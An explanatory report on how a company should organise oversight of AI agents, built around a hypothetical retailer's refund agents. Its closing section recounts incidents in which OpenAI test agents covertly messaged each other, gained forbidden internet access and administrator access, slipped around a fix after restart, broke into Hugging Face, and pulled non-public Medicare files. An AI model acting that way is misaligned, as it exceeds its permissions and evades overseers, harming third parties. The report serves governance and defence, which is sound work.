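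Evidence on better screens is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of what an agent had done. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant that cited its sources helped people check debt cases in which the court could rule by default. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and checking took over 25% less time. The results may differ because the court reviewers had specific requirements to check and the assistant pointed them to the evidence for each. With a 25% saving, the retailer would need 15 reviewers instead of 20, or could keep all 20 and use the 45 seconds saved per case for a closer look.

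Most of these experiments used people with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on AI and four in which they didn't. All four involved experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, and studies of that kind generally found much weaker evidence of over-reliance. So trained reviewers who care about the result will probably do better than the volunteers. But none of these studies followed reviewers through months of mostly correct refunds, which is the condition the retailer should worry about.

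### Ashby's law and the CASE framework

Spotting a fault only helps if someone can respond suitably. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations), formulated the law of requisite variety, which states that a controller needs at least as many responses as the disturbances it must counter. For example, a heater can't keep a room at 20 degrees in both January and July because it can't cool the room.

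If the retailer's operator can only stop an agent or leave it running, she can deal well enough with one that pays every refund twice. But stopping is a poor response to an agent that follows last year's returns policy, because that agent needs the new policy. Stopping it also does nothing to resolve the claims it has already caused.

Telukunta and colleagues apply the law to people who oversee agents. Their CASE framework assigns a different discipline to each scale: control theory to a single agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents that affect each other, supervisory cybernetics to people and the agents they supervise, and engineering operations to the company's whole fleet. For the people, they propose this condition:

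*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents)

*V*(agents) is the variety of behaviour that needs controlling at the busiest time, and *V*(human) is the variety that staff can deal with unaided. *G* is the factor by which tools and organisation extend what staff can do. Sorting alarms automatically, summarising cases and escalating only exceptions all raise *G*. A company can also reduce *V*(agents), for example by banning supplier claims that lack a photograph.

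The condition gets harder to meet as a company adds agents. Two hundred agents form 19,900 possible pairs, and 400 form 79,800, while the number of staff may stay the same. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that a company that makes agents easy to launch will outgrow its oversight unless it improves oversight at the same time. They would block a launch until the condition is met.

This argument does not rest on measurements. Telukunta and colleagues admit that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in practice, so it would be difficult to block a launch on that basis. Their three studies classify 62 public incidents, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments, but none tests how many agents a person can oversee. Counting possible pairs of agents also exaggerates the problem, since most of the retailer's agents never affect each other, and a thousand identical wrong refunds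 may need only one response.

They also claim that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", but their mathematics doesn't establish this. They write the law as *H*(O) ≥ *H*(A) − *H*(A|O), where *H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, A is the agents' behaviour and O is the overseers'. The right-hand side is the information that A and O share, which can never exceed *H*(O), so the condition holds for any overseers, even those who pay no attention to the agents. The simpler reason to give overseers more help is that their attention doesn't grow with the agents' work.

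That observation is sound, and the retailer can use Ashby's idea without calculating anything. The workflow owners list the faults they know about, the response to each, and who can carry it out. *Operating Model* calls such instructions runbooks and recommends writing them before anything fails. If the only response listed for "outdated returns policy" is "stop all refunds", the operator needs another option, such as sending those cases to clerks. Faults that aren't on the list will still occur, which is a reason to have an incident lead who can improvise.

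### Drills and measures

Telukunta and colleagues recommend a quarterly drill in which staff override agents and record how long it takes. They write from experience of running agent platforms that "mechanisms that are not drilled decay", but give no figures. They are probably right, since people lose passwords, change jobs and forget how to stop particular agents.

The retailer could run a realistic drill by having a test agent start paying false refunds to a dummy account on a Saturday, without telling the operator. The main measure is the time from alarm to stop. At 40 refunds an hour and £180 each, a real fault would cost £120 a minute, or £2,400 over a 20-minute delay. Timing each stage separately helps identify the cause of a delay. If the operator took 15 minutes to notice the alarm, there may be too many alarms. If she spent that time looking for someone to give permission, she needs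 clearer authority, and faster software wouldn't help.

Every agent should have an owner, and the register will probably list one for each. A better test than checking the register is to pick 20 agents at random each month and ring their listed owners. If three of them have left or say the agent isn't theirs, about 30 of the 200 agents may have the same problem, although a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate.

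It's harder to measure how many escalations reviewers approve unread. The control plane can count approvals where the reviewer never opened the customer's message, but this is a minimum, since people can open a message without reading it. Review speed is an unreliable sign. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed defects were quicker, but in Beck and colleagues' experiment right and wrong answers both took an average of 55 seconds. Planting errors is a more direct test. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 planted errors, they spot 70% rather than 80%, and 580 errors a day get through instead of 520. The retailer should use the result to fix the screen, the workload or the triggers before it blames a reviewer, who could otherwise become a moral crumple zone.

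Telukunta and colleagues would also give the agents an error budget, which is the number of decisions multiplied by the share that the company allows to be wrong. With 100,000 decisions a day and a target of 99% correct, the budget is 1,000 errors a day. As the agents use it up, they lose autonomy and people approve more of their work. However, the retailer can count only the errors it finds, so careless reviewing would make the agents look more accurate than they are. The retailer should therefore measure errors using samples that someone has checked thoroughly. It should also give more weight to a false supplier claim than to a clumsy email.

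The last thing to test is whether staff can continue the work by hand when the agents are paused. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's old warning that automating routine work leaves people with less of the experience they need when the automation fails. One interviewee complained that their own coding skills were "getting rusty". If a clerk takes six minutes over a refund, 400 refunds take 40 hours, or eight clerks working five hours each, and the retailer may no longer have eight people who remember how to process them.

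The company could pause the refund agents for a day in February and count how many refunds the clerks complete and how many they get wrong. If they complete only 100, a pause in December would add at least 300 refunds a day to the backlog. The operating chief could then train more clerks in the autumn, and the returns manager could decide in advance which customers to pay first.

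## What goes wrong when the wrong person or function is in charge

Regular drills measure how quickly the retailer's staff can stop an agent, but they won't show that the retailer gave central authority to the wrong executive. That kind of mistake becomes visible over months, as some decisions never get made and others always go the same way. Some of these failures have been recorded, mostly with older technologies, but for others there are only arguments about incentives.

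When central authority fails, replacing the person who holds it helps if the fault lies with that person, who may lack knowledge, time or standing. It does little if the fault lies with the function, because a successor would inherit the same bonus, reports and limits on what they can order. A rough test is whether the most capable person available would probably make the same mistake in that job. If so, the company should change the job or move the authority.

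A quarrel between executives can leave a lasting fault in the reporting structure. In 2017 attackers stole data on 148 million people from Equifax, a US credit reporting company. *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the security chief reported to the chief legal officer and had no direct authority over the IT staff who had to carry out her policies. According to SANS, which trains security specialists, Equifax had adopted this arrangement about ten years earlier because the security chief and CIO at the time couldn't work together. It was still in place when the breach happened.

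SANS considers that reporting line the ultimate reason for the breach. If that is right, it counts against the retailer's choice of a risk chief outside the IT department. The *Equifax Report* (2018), by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority, more convincingly blames unclear lines of authority, which left a gap between writing IT policy and carrying it out. A security chief outside IT with the power to order fixes and check that engineers made them might well have done better than one who worked for the CIO. The retailer's risk chief has that power in writing, but she would be in much the same position as Equifax's security chief if IT stopped acting on her orders.

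### Technology and operations chiefs

Suppose the retailer had put its CIO in charge instead. Every Monday she gets a report on how long the control plane was running and how fast the refund agents responded. If 20 of each day's 400 refunds carry a wrong code, the retailer loses £3,600 a day, but neither figure changes. An hour's outage only delays about 17 refunds, but it makes the report look bad. She will work hard to prevent outages, and may not hear about the miscoded refunds until a manufacturer complains.

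Pantsjoha, who builds agent platforms for companies, thinks engineers can judge whether a platform is healthy but only a business owner can judge whether its output is right. In *The Agentic Enterprise Needs an Owner*, he calls a healthy platform with wrong output "a green platform serving a confidently wrong answer". His argument is plausible, but he describes no company where this happened.

Two early signs are that customers and suppliers find most of the faults before staff do, and that engineers close complaints because the software worked as designed. Replacing the CIO wouldn't help, because a new one would get the same Monday report. The retailer should add a figure to that report, the share of wrong codes in the returns manager's daily sample, and require a pause when it passes a set level. If the CIO still puts off those pauses after a few months, the authority should move to someone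 else.

The operating chief would notice the wrong refunds sooner, but he has more reason to put up with them. If the agents save 40 hours of clerks' work a day at £20 an hour, his department saves £800 a day, while the £3,600 of wrong refunds and the disputed supplier claims appear in other departments' accounts. His department's accounts would look better still if he extended the agents to exchanges and gift cards, even though the company is losing money on the work they already do.

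There seems to be no published study of whether executives with this kind of bonus tolerate more faulty agents. The closest documented case is again Equifax, where the whole company put growth ahead of control. Crowell & Moring recount that Equifax expanded aggressively through acquisitions, had no complete inventory of its IT systems, and turned down several staff requests for resources to create one.

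At the retailer, the warning signs would be savings reported without the losses, limits raised before testing has finished, and pauses postponed until after the next busy period. Charging the losses to the operating chief's budget would improve his incentives, but it wouldn't cover harm that can't be billed, such as a manufacturer losing trust in the retailer's claims. Someone else should therefore take over the power to pause, while he continues to run refunds.

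### Slow approval and unregistered agents

The risk chief, whom the retailer chose, is more likely to fail by being too slow. Suppose purchasing wants an agent that compares suppliers' catalogues, but her queue is six weeks long, so a buyer sets one up in an afternoon under his own login. The risk chief can't pause that agent because she doesn't know it exists, so her caution has reduced her control. The senior lawyer, who might hold the job in a smaller company, could make the same mistake.

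Many employees say they behave like the buyer. City AM's *Controlling the sprawl of shadow AI* reports that 57% of workers find the approval process too slow or difficult, and that 80% use unapproved tools because they are faster and easier. In *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* (2026) by Merge, a software company with a commercial interest in the problem, 28% of employees said IT's approval was so slow that they skipped asking. TechIntelPro reports that 51% of 2,000 employees surveyed at large companies in Britain and the United States connected unapproved AI tools to other work systems. Connecting a tool this way comes closest to running an unregistered agent, because the tool may be able to change records as well as answer questions.

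These surveys make it fairly clear that slow approval pushes people towards unapproved tools. But they cover AI tools in general, and the only approver they identify is the IT department, so they don't show that companies with a risk or legal chief in charge have more unregistered agents. City AM also reports that 49% of workers say approved tools don't meet their needs, a problem faster approval wouldn't fix.

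The harm is harder to measure. City AM writes that 58% of executives reported an AI-related security incident at their organisation. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) gives the same percentage but includes close calls. If City AM took its figure from Okta, it counted near misses as incidents. Okta sells identity software, and its figure doesn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

To check whether employees are bypassing the risk chief, the retailer can look for a fall in applications to her while AI subscriptions in expense claims rise. It should also be suspicious if a department that is enthusiastic about AI registers no agents for months. Before giving her authority to someone else, the retailer should try setting her a deadline. If she hasn't answered an application within two days, an agent that only reads public information could start work without her approval. A month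 in which departments can register existing agents without penalty would also help her find them.

The risk chief is slow partly because her role brings her little credit for approving agents. Including the length of her queue in the board's quarterly report would partly correct this. If she has enough staff and a deadline and still won't decide, the fault is probably hers, and the retailer needs a different risk chief. Giving the CIO or the operating chief authority over approvals would shorten the queue but bring back their conflicts of interest.

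### Agents on the organisation chart

A personnel chief with central authority over agents might manage them like staff, with job titles, targets and performance reviews. *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a precedent. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers, but after criticism it withdrew some of the "rights" it had planned for them.

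Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether calling an AI agent an "employee" changes how carefully people check its work. They asked 1,261 personnel and finance managers to review five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had. Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes.

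Labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made a difference only among the 23% of managers whose companies already listed agents on an organisation or workflow chart. In that group, managers who thought they were checking an AI employee's work caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought a tool had produced it. The paper's figures imply that they caught about 37% of the errors, compared with 44%. They were also more likely to ask for someone else's review, at roughly 72% against 50%, and they assigned less accountability to themselves and more to the AI.

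The result is weaker than it looks because the group contains only about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 for each label, and an effect found in only one part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance. Wiles and colleagues also marked the paper as preliminary. Companies that put agents on charts tend to be larger and keener on AI, so something other than the chart may make their managers susceptible to the label.

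Later accounts largely omit these limits. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a version published in *Harvard Business Review*, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18% fewer errors. It does not mention that the working paper found no clear effect in the full sample. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* likewise applies the 44% rise in requests for review to managers in general.

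There is some experimental evidence that the label can weaken checking, but none that personnel chiefs are more likely than anyone else to use it. A CIO could also give an agent a name and a job title. The problem specific to a personnel chief is that her job gives her no engineers and no power to revoke a login.

One early sign comes from a participant quoted by PYMNTS, who described colleagues blaming every error on an AI system called Kevin. At the retailer, customer service staff might similarly say "Kevin" had miscoded the coffee machine, and nobody would ring the team leader. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and setting review standards so that people don't pass documents on unchecked. There's also little reason to keep the label, since MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, reports that it failed to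 increase adoption of AI in the experiment. The power to stop agents should move to someone who has engineers, while the personnel chief remains responsible for training the clerks.

### The chief digital officer and the powerless CAIO

A chief AI officer (CAIO) without the power to pause an agent can see that it is getting refunds wrong and ask customer service to pause it, but customer service can put off looking into the problem until after Christmas. Jacob Dencik, a research director at IBM, says in IBM's article on the role that CAIOs used to be "more figureheads" who promoted AI, though he thinks they now drive real change. Few CAIOs have held the job long enough to show how it tends to end, but companies went through something similar with chief digital officers in the 2010s.

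A chief digital officer was an executive in charge of moving a company's business onto digital technology. According to Hiller's 2021 doctoral thesis, *The Chief Digital Officer Position and Its Firm-Level Impact*, MTV Networks appointed the first known one in 2005. PwC found that 6% of the world's 2,500 largest listed companies had one in 2014, 19% in 2016 and 21% in 2018. The number of companies creating the post fell from 160 in 2016 to 54 in 2018. The two-point rise between those years was a net gain of only about 50 companies, so others had probably started to abolish the post.

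*From dazzling to departed* (Wade, 2020) describes how the job typically went. Companies hired more than 70% of these officers from outside. A new officer was given wide responsibilities and made exciting presentations, and other executives supported the plans in public. But when the officer tried to coordinate projects, the teams running them saw it as meddling. Colleagues returned calls more slowly and cancelled meetings, though the officer was still invited to outside conferences. Eventually the company cut back the officer's team, and the officer left the role after 31 months on average. More than three-quarters left the company altogether.

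One of these officers told Wade that you can't make a powerful general manager use a central digital hub while that manager is successful. Wade concludes that most of the officers were competent and that their companies had set them up to fail, which would mean the fault lay with the function rather than the person. The early signs he lists are useful because a company can check them in a calendar. But his account of the causes relies heavily on the officers, who had some reason to blame their companies.

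PwC explains the decline differently, arguing that a good chief digital officer works towards making the job unnecessary, so a short stay may mean success. That is probably true of some of them, but it fits less well with the three-quarters who left their companies. A company would presumably want to keep an executive who had just transformed it, although a successful executive would also get better offers elsewhere.

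Hiller compared companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms that had a chief digital officer with similar ones that didn't. He found no evidence that the post improved return on assets or Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Some kinds of chief digital officer, and some pairings with a CIO or a particular kind of chief executive, had better results than others. But one executive could do useful work without changing the profits of a company that size, so the finding doesn't prove that the role failed.

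*Chief Digital Officers* (Firk, Hanelt and colleagues, 2021) warns that having a chief digital officer can start power struggles and make other executives think that one person will carry the whole burden. The study examined why companies created the post, using data on 913 American and European firms from 2010 to 2018. Companies were more likely to have one if they needed to change urgently or had a lot to coordinate. Over the period, urgency came to matter less and coordination more. These findings support having someone to coordinate agents that cross departments, but they don't show that the person succeeds.

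Chief data officers, also abbreviated CDO, have had similar trouble. In a survey described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Chief Data Officer Role*, 53.7% of chief data officers served less than three years, and only 47.6% of organisations called the role very successful and well established. Ajai Sehgal, who holds a similar post at the Mayo Clinic, told MIT Sloan that creating the role takes responsibility away from an existing executive, often the CIO. He said that if the two don't agree on who does what, the newcomer has "an adversary" for the rest of their tenure.

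Good evidence shows that chief digital officers had short tenures and often met resistance. The claims that weak powers caused their failures and that CAIOs will fail the same way have not been established. Chief digital officers mostly needed other departments to build things with them. An executive who can revoke an agent's login depends less on other departments' goodwill, but a CAIO who can only make requests is in the same position as the chief digital officers were.

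Hacking Digital's *Making the CDO Role a Success* recommends designing the job around its place in the organisation, funding, jurisdiction and decision rights. At the retailer, that would mean giving a CAIO the same written powers as the risk chief, including over agents that departments rent from suppliers. The retailer can check whether these powers work in practice by counting how many pauses the CAIO requested last quarter and how many happened. If the chief executive won't sign such terms, the authority should go to an executive who already has enough power to use it.

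### A busy chief executive and an idle committee

Suppose only the chief executive can pause an AI agent, and the share of refunds coded as damage jumps from 6% to 20% on a Saturday morning. The 56 extra refunds a day, at £180 each, cost about £10,000, so waiting until he is free on Monday costs about £20,000. The problem is the function rather than the person, because any chief executive would be short of time.

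Wernicke wants chief executives to lead on AI, but he warns that those who get involved in delivery become bottlenecks and those who avoid governance questions cause gridlock. In his view, a chief executive who only approves a budget and attends a quarterly review is delegating rather than leading. He cites BCG research in which companies whose leaders were personally engaged with AI were twelve times more likely to be among the top 5% at creating value from it. But successful projects also attract leaders' attention, and being engaged with AI is different from being available to pause an agent. So Wernicke argues that absent chief executives cause harm, but he does not document it.

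When a chief executive's control of the command centre is causing problems, staff save up decisions for his next free hour, and department heads give different accounts of what he wants. He can fix this with a single letter that gives someone else the power to pause agents and keeps the final say on appeals for himself.

A committee can fail even when all its members have time. At the retailer's monthly AI meeting, the risk chief might mention that the damage codes look odd. The operating chief promises some figures, the CIO reports that the agents are running normally, and everyone leaves thinking somebody else will look into the codes. Such arrangements seem fairly common. In July 2026 BSI, the British standards body, reported limited evidence that organisations consistently had clear owners for AI, and said some were using boards or committees.

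One explanation comes from Smith's research for Catalyst, an organisation that studies workplaces. Organisations often call a matter such as culture or ethics "everyone's responsibility", but the responsibility becomes diffuse if they have no deliberate ways of holding people to it. Smith's survey was about inclusive culture, so it applies to AI only by analogy. It didn't measure whether agents overseen by a committee do more harm. The financial risks also differ, since diffuse responsibility for culture is unlikely to cost a company £10,000 in a day.

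Equifax is the clearest documented case of diffuse responsibility for technology. Crowell & Moring report that its policy for installing security fixes effectively worked "on the honor system". The company relied on employees to name themselves as owners of particular systems, and didn't clearly assign anyone to keep each one up to date. Attackers got in through software with a known weakness.

Tim Crawford, the adviser IBM interviewed, recommends councils with members from across the company to set priorities and limits. Committees suit that work but are too slow to stop an agent. At the retailer, an agenda item that comes back for a third month, or minutes that list actions without names, would be a sign that nobody is responsible for acting. Replacing the members won't help, because the new ones could also wait for each other. One member should have the power to pause agents between meetings,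 and should have to explain the decision at the next one.

### Suppliers that keep running what they built

A contractor builds the retailer's refund agents, and when the project ends, nobody at the retailer is ready to take them over. The contractor's engineers keep running them because refunds would otherwise stop. Pantsjoha thinks this looks helpful but hides the lack of an owner and removes the pressure to hire one. He accepts it for six to twelve months, but not permanently. The contractor also has little reason to hand the agents over while it earns fees for running them.

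One documented case of poor control over a supplier involved ordinary IT rather than AI agents. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a supplier called SABIS. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million for failings in its operational resilience, and the Bank of England announced a separate fine of £81,620 for TSB's former CIO, who had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier adequately. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that eight weeks before the move TSB still hadn't ensured that SABIS's arrangements for managing its own suppliers were complete and followed the bank's policy. SABIS had acknowledged a gap in its controls.

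TSB did have a named owner, its CIO, who was in charge of the relationship with SABIS. But according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates British banks, he shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager. The regulator treated the result as a failing of both the CIO and the bank. The retailer should likewise hold both the individual and the company responsible, which means giving one of its own employees the power to supervise the contractor and checking that this person uses it.

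Pantsjoha recommends that the future owner join the project on its first day. He admits that this costs more at first, but it seems worth it for agents that pay out money. He also writes that Microsoft requires a named human sponsor for each agent identity and transfers the role to the sponsor's manager if the sponsor leaves. This keeps a name in the register, but the manager may know nothing about refunds.

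If only the contractor's staff can change or stop the agents, the retailer has lost control of them. It can check whether this is so by having its own employees change an agent's instruction, restore the old version and stop the agent without outside help. The contract should set a date for the handover. If the retailer can't find anyone to take over the agents by then, it should probably run fewer of them.

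### An agent that supervises other agents

An orchestrator that assigns work to other agents may be a poor choice to approve that work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a small shop at the AI company's office. An agent called Claudius ran the shop and kept giving discounts. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then gave it a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

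Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop all the revenue. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite its AI manager. The two agents also agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that a US law of 1958 forbids such contracts.

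Anthropic attributes much of this to the two agents running on the same model, which gave them many of the same blind spots. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the manager did. The failure occurred in one small shop, with models from 2025 and colleagues who were deliberately trying to trick the agents. A newer manager agent might do much better, but the retailer would be unwise to assume so.

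*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) takes a more hopeful view. It proposes a manager agent that inspects work, sends messages and makes its reasoning traceable, which could help people see who controlled what. All the participants, human and AI, would then share responsibility according to their actual control. Better records would help, but Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers on the experiment with labels, told Fortune (2026) that a company can't hire, fire or review an AI, so "there can't actually be accountability for an AI". Nobody would therefore answer for the manager agent's share of responsibility.

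Signs of trouble include a supervising agent that approves nearly everything, and losses that shift from one category to another, as they did when refunds replaced discounts. The retailer can test the supervising agent with planted errors, as it does its reviewers, and can try building it on a different model. It can still use the agent to sort cases, but a person must be able to see the cases it approved and stop both agents.

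### When to move the authority

The retailer should change the terms of the role when the person in charge would use the authority well but lacks something the company can supply, such as time, staff or a signed letter. It should move the authority elsewhere when that person's other duties give them a lasting reason not to use it, or when the powers they lack belong to another function. If changing the terms hasn't worked after about three months, the retailer has reason to reconsider whether to move the authority.

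Sometimes the problem is the person in charge, and the role's powers can stay as they are. In ITPro's *Are chief AI officers here to stay?*, Joe Markwith of the IT company CDW says companies tend to choose technically minded chief AI officers, and he advises against it. A chief AI officer who can't tell a doubtful refund from a good one might need a deputy from the returns department, or might be the wrong person for the job.

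Moving the authority also causes problems. The new holder has to learn the job while 200 agents keep working, and department heads who resisted the previous holder may conclude that resistance works. The chief executive should therefore check the record of pauses before acting on a complaint from someone whose agent was recently stopped.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Move or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
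| Uptime is excellent, but suppliers find the faults first | The CIO measures whether agents run, not whether they are right | Add wrong codes from checked samples to her report; require a pause above a set level | Repair, then move if she puts off the pauses |
| Every pause waits until after the next busy period | The operating chief gains from wider deployment | Charge losses to his budget and let someone independent order pauses | Move the power to pause; he keeps running refunds |
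| Applications fall while spending on AI subscriptions rises | Risk or legal approval is too slow | Set deadlines, a quick route for harmless agents and a month for registering without penalty | Repair; replace the person if delays continue |
| Staff blame "Kevin" and pass his work on unchecked | The personnel chief treats agents as staff | Put the accountable lead's name beside each agent | Move the power to stop to someone with engineers |
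| Departments ignore the CAIO's requests | The CAIO has a title and no power | Grant a budget, engineers and the power to pause, in writing | Repair; move if the chief executive won't sign |
| Decisions wait for the chief executive's next free hour | He owns AI in name but has no time | Delegate pauses and keep appeals | Move the daily authority |
| The same item returns to the committee every month | No member has to act | Let one member decide between meetings | Move the power to that member |
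| Only the contractor's staff can change or stop an agent | The retailer never took it over | Appoint an owner, set a handover date and test staff without outside help | Move control to an employee |
| A supervising agent approves nearly everything | It may share the other agents' blind spots | Plant errors, add fixed rules and try another model | Move approval to a person |
| The holder has the powers and no conflict of interest, but decides badly | The individual lacks knowledge or judgement | Add an expert deputy or appoint someone else | Leave the authority with the function |

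## What real incidents show about central oversight

Much of the evidence about misplaced authority comes from older technology, such as Equifax's unpatched software, but several failures involving AI agents became public in some detail in 2026. They are easiest to compare by asking who owned the agents, who could see what they were doing, who could stop them, whom the company told and when, and what it changed afterwards.

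The most detailed accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were training or testing their own AI models at the time. In most cases, they had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well the models could break into computer systems. A retailer's agents don't do that kind of work, so the incidents are little help in estimating how often refund agents go wrong. They are more useful for understanding how a warning gets lost inside a company.

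### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI owned the agents and ran the test on its own systems, so in principle its staff could have seen and stopped everything.

OpenAI meant the agents in this test to work separately, but they had started leaving each other messages on an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alarm went off. The on-call responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, responders found that someone had gained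 administrator access to it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Someone who had seen all three reports might well have kept the tests closed. This is easier to say in hindsight, because the agents' task was to attack software, so suspicious activity probably looked like part of the test. The retailer's mistaken refund went through for a similar reason.

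Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These problems need different remedies. Better monitoring would help with missed signs, but on 27 June the alarm worked, and the responders made the wrong decision even though they understood roughly what the agents were doing.

The restart on 7 July was also a mistake. Staff had closed the route they knew about, but the agents reached the internet by another the next day. OpenAI's account doesn't name anyone who approved the restart.

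Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data. A new alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the connection on 20 July, and they told Hugging Face and blocked the test that day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the agents' family of models had ended, but they later found another copy, which they shut down on 29 July. This suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where its models were running.

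The independent investigation doesn't establish how well OpenAI's managers responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The investigators studied how the agents behaved, and Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the response after 19 July, so most of what is public about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

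### A central way to stop agents

After the attack, OpenAI set out to centralise its incident response by defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause an activity, notify the people affected or approve a restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company paused some training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work (alignment means making models behave as intended).

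The most useful change is probably that OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alarms to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test continued although nobody had shown that it was safe. Fortune (2026) describes the new pause as automatic, but in August OpenAI was still building the automatic version and relied on people to pause the activity.

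The monitoring system can also take up to 30 minutes to notify anyone, so an activity could continue for an hour before responders have to pause it. At the retailer, 40 false refunds in that hour would cost £7,200.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a control plane for its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets its own number, and that the software running the models checks this number with Control Room before producing any output. Once someone stops a job, the models stop producing output for it within 35 seconds. Jobs that use agents also need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

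Control Room works much like the retailer's rule that an agent without a register entry gets no login. It puts the check in the software that runs the models because research teams write their own code and change it often. A company with many departments could similarly put its checks in the payment system, for example, without changing each department's instructions.

At the retailer's rate of £120 a minute, 35 seconds would cost £70, so how long people take to decide matters far more than how long the software takes to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the jobs that depend on it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. Researchers can usually wait for a repair more easily than the retailer's customers can in December.

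Some evidence from OpenAI itself suggests that the company now notices problems sooner. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July incident in which the new monitoring alerted staff more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI had used what it learned from that incident to improve the monitoring, so the replay probably makes the system look better than it is.

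An incident in September is a fairer test. A model reached the internet during training, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, when it resumed with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. The incident is evidence that the faster alarms work, and it shows some willingness to pause training. It doesn't show how well the new stop system works, because it happened before OpenAI announced Control Room.

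### The Medicare files

In June another OpenAI agent, also without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The company discovered the breach only when it searched its records of past training and tests after the Hugging Face attack.

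Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to Australia's parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
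| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach before it told the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that it is better to tell people even when it has only partial information (*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Information Age).

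It's reasonable to check the facts before raising an alarm, but a short warning in August would have let the agency start fixing the portal a month earlier. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself.

OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Hugging Face was already looking for its attacker and could help confirm the match, while nobody in Australia was asking questions. On 26 August OpenAI also published its plan to clarify who decides about notifying affected people. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. Even after publishing the plan, it took two more weeks to send the email.

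Services Australia also lost time because OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The agency has security analysts on duty around the clock, but its staff began checking whether the weakness was real only after the weekend. The retailer could miss a warning in the same way if a manufacturer wrote to a general address about false claims. It needs an address for such warnings that the operator on duty monitors, and a current contact at each supplier its agents deal with.

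According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the October hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

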